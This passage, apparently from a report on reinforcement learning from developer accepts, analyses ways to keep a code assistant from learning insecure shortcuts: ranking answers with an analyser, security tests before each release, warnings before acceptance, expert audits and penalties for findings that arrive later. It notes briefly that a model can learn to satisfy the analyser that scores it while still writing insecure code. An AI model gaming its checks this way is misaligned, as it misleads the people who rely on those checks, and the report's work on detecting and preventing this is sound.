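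A simpler option is to leave the model as it is, generate several answers and show only the one that an analyser-based ranking puts first. Developers couldn't accept the lower-ranked answers, so fewer acceptances of insecure code would reach training. Kadam compared this method with 66 techniques for improving code, and only one beat it on its main target by more than the margin of error. The main drawback is the computing power needed to generate the answers that are discarded.

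### Security tests before release

Cursor could add tests for particular shortcuts to the regression tests it runs before each Composer release. If a new version wrote `verify=False` more often than a set limit, the company would keep the previous version. This would catch a harmful change whether it came from accepts, functional tests or new instructions.

The limit has to be relative to a fixed older version. Suppose Cursor blocked any version that wrote the flaw three percentage points more often than its predecessor. If each release raised the rate by a tenth of a point, Cursor would block none of them, but with a release every five hours the rate would rise three points in about six days.

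Frequent releases also produce false alarms. A test that blocks a version when its flaw rate is two standard errors too high would block about one harmless release in 44, or one every nine days at that pace. If the company tested ten flaws separately, it would block about one harmless release in five. It could rerun the test with fresh requests before deciding, though this would add some delay.

The test should not use the same analyser as the reward, because a model that has learned to satisfy the analyser would pass even if its code were insecure. Programs repaired under a language model's supervision similarly passed until Le and colleagues applied their hidden tests. Even with independent tests, the company would miss any flaw it hadn't thought to test for.

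### Warnings before acceptance

A warning beside a flawed suggestion could change the feedback itself, because developers who heed it stop accepting the flaw. Suppose the better invented analyser triggers the warnings, and a share $w$ of developers who would otherwise have accepted a flagged suggestion reject it. The secure repair is then accepted more often if

$$0.30\,(1 - 0.05w) > 0.36\,(1 - 0.40w)$$

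which requires $w$ to exceed about 47%. With CodeQL's measured rates, about 90% of those developers would have to heed the warning.

It is uncertain whether enough developers would respond to the warning. Lunghi and colleagues cite research showing that developers tend to ignore static analysers' false alarms. A specific warning, such as that the script will send its password to any server that answers, might work better than a general one. The company could measure the warning's effect by showing it to a random half of the developers who receive the same kind of suggestion.

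Warnings also take time, which matters for completions that appear while someone types. When Lunghi and colleagues ran an analyser after every line and had a fast model rewrite flagged code, generation took 3.4 to 9.6 times as long. Checking each suggestion once, without rewriting it, should be quicker. If the analyser misses a flaw, developers might take the lack of a warning as a sign that the code is safe.

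### Expert review of a random sample

Expert review can estimate the detection and false-alarm rates that determine the penalty. If experts examine 500 random suggestions and find 60 insecure ones, of which the analyser flagged 24, the estimated detection rate is 40%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. If the false-alarm rate is 5%, the minimum penalty could be between 0.13 and 0.27. A cautious company would choose the higher figure, since the average penalty on secure suggestions would still be small.

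At ten minutes each, 500 reviews take about 83 hours, so the company can't repeat them for every release. The sample would also often miss rare flaws. If one suggestion in a thousand has a particular flaw, there is a 61% chance that none of the 500 has it.

Experts also disagree about what counts as insecure. Lunghi and colleagues had two software engineers, with eight and seven years of experience, judge the same 50 programs, and they agreed on only 33. One considered 40% insecure and the other 66%. An audit's flaw rate can therefore depend heavily on who judges the code. The company needs written criteria and a second opinion on at least part of the sample. Reviewers would probably agree on what `verify=False` does, though not always on whether it matters in a script that only contacts a test server.

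### Findings that arrive later

Code reviewers and security teams sometimes find a flaw weeks after a developer accepted the code. The company could then subtract a penalty from the reward for the original suggestion. If reviewers trace 10% of insecure suggestions back to the assistant and never flag a secure one by mistake, the penalty for each finding has to exceed 0.06/0.10, or 0.6.

Incident reports are much rarer. If only one insecure suggestion in a thousand leads to a report, the penalty has to exceed 60, which is 80 times the reward for an accept. Such rare, large penalties would make the reward for insecure suggestions about four times as noisy. The reports would probably be more useful for deciding which flaws to add to the analyser and the release tests.

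Someone also has to trace the security finding back to the assistant's suggestion. By then, a developer may have edited the line, moved it to another file or copied it into a new project. GitHub hosts many code reviews and makes a coding assistant, so it could trace some findings if its customers allow it. Review records, as Lunghi and colleagues use the term, would still contain few of the logic and configuration flaws that analysers miss, unless human reviewers caught them.

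A project whose code nobody reviews produces no findings, however many flaws it contains. If the company treated the lack of findings as a sign of secure code, it would reward insecure suggestions most where they were least likely to be caught. It could train only on findings from reviewed projects, but many of those projects probably belong to the business customers whose data GitHub leaves out of training.
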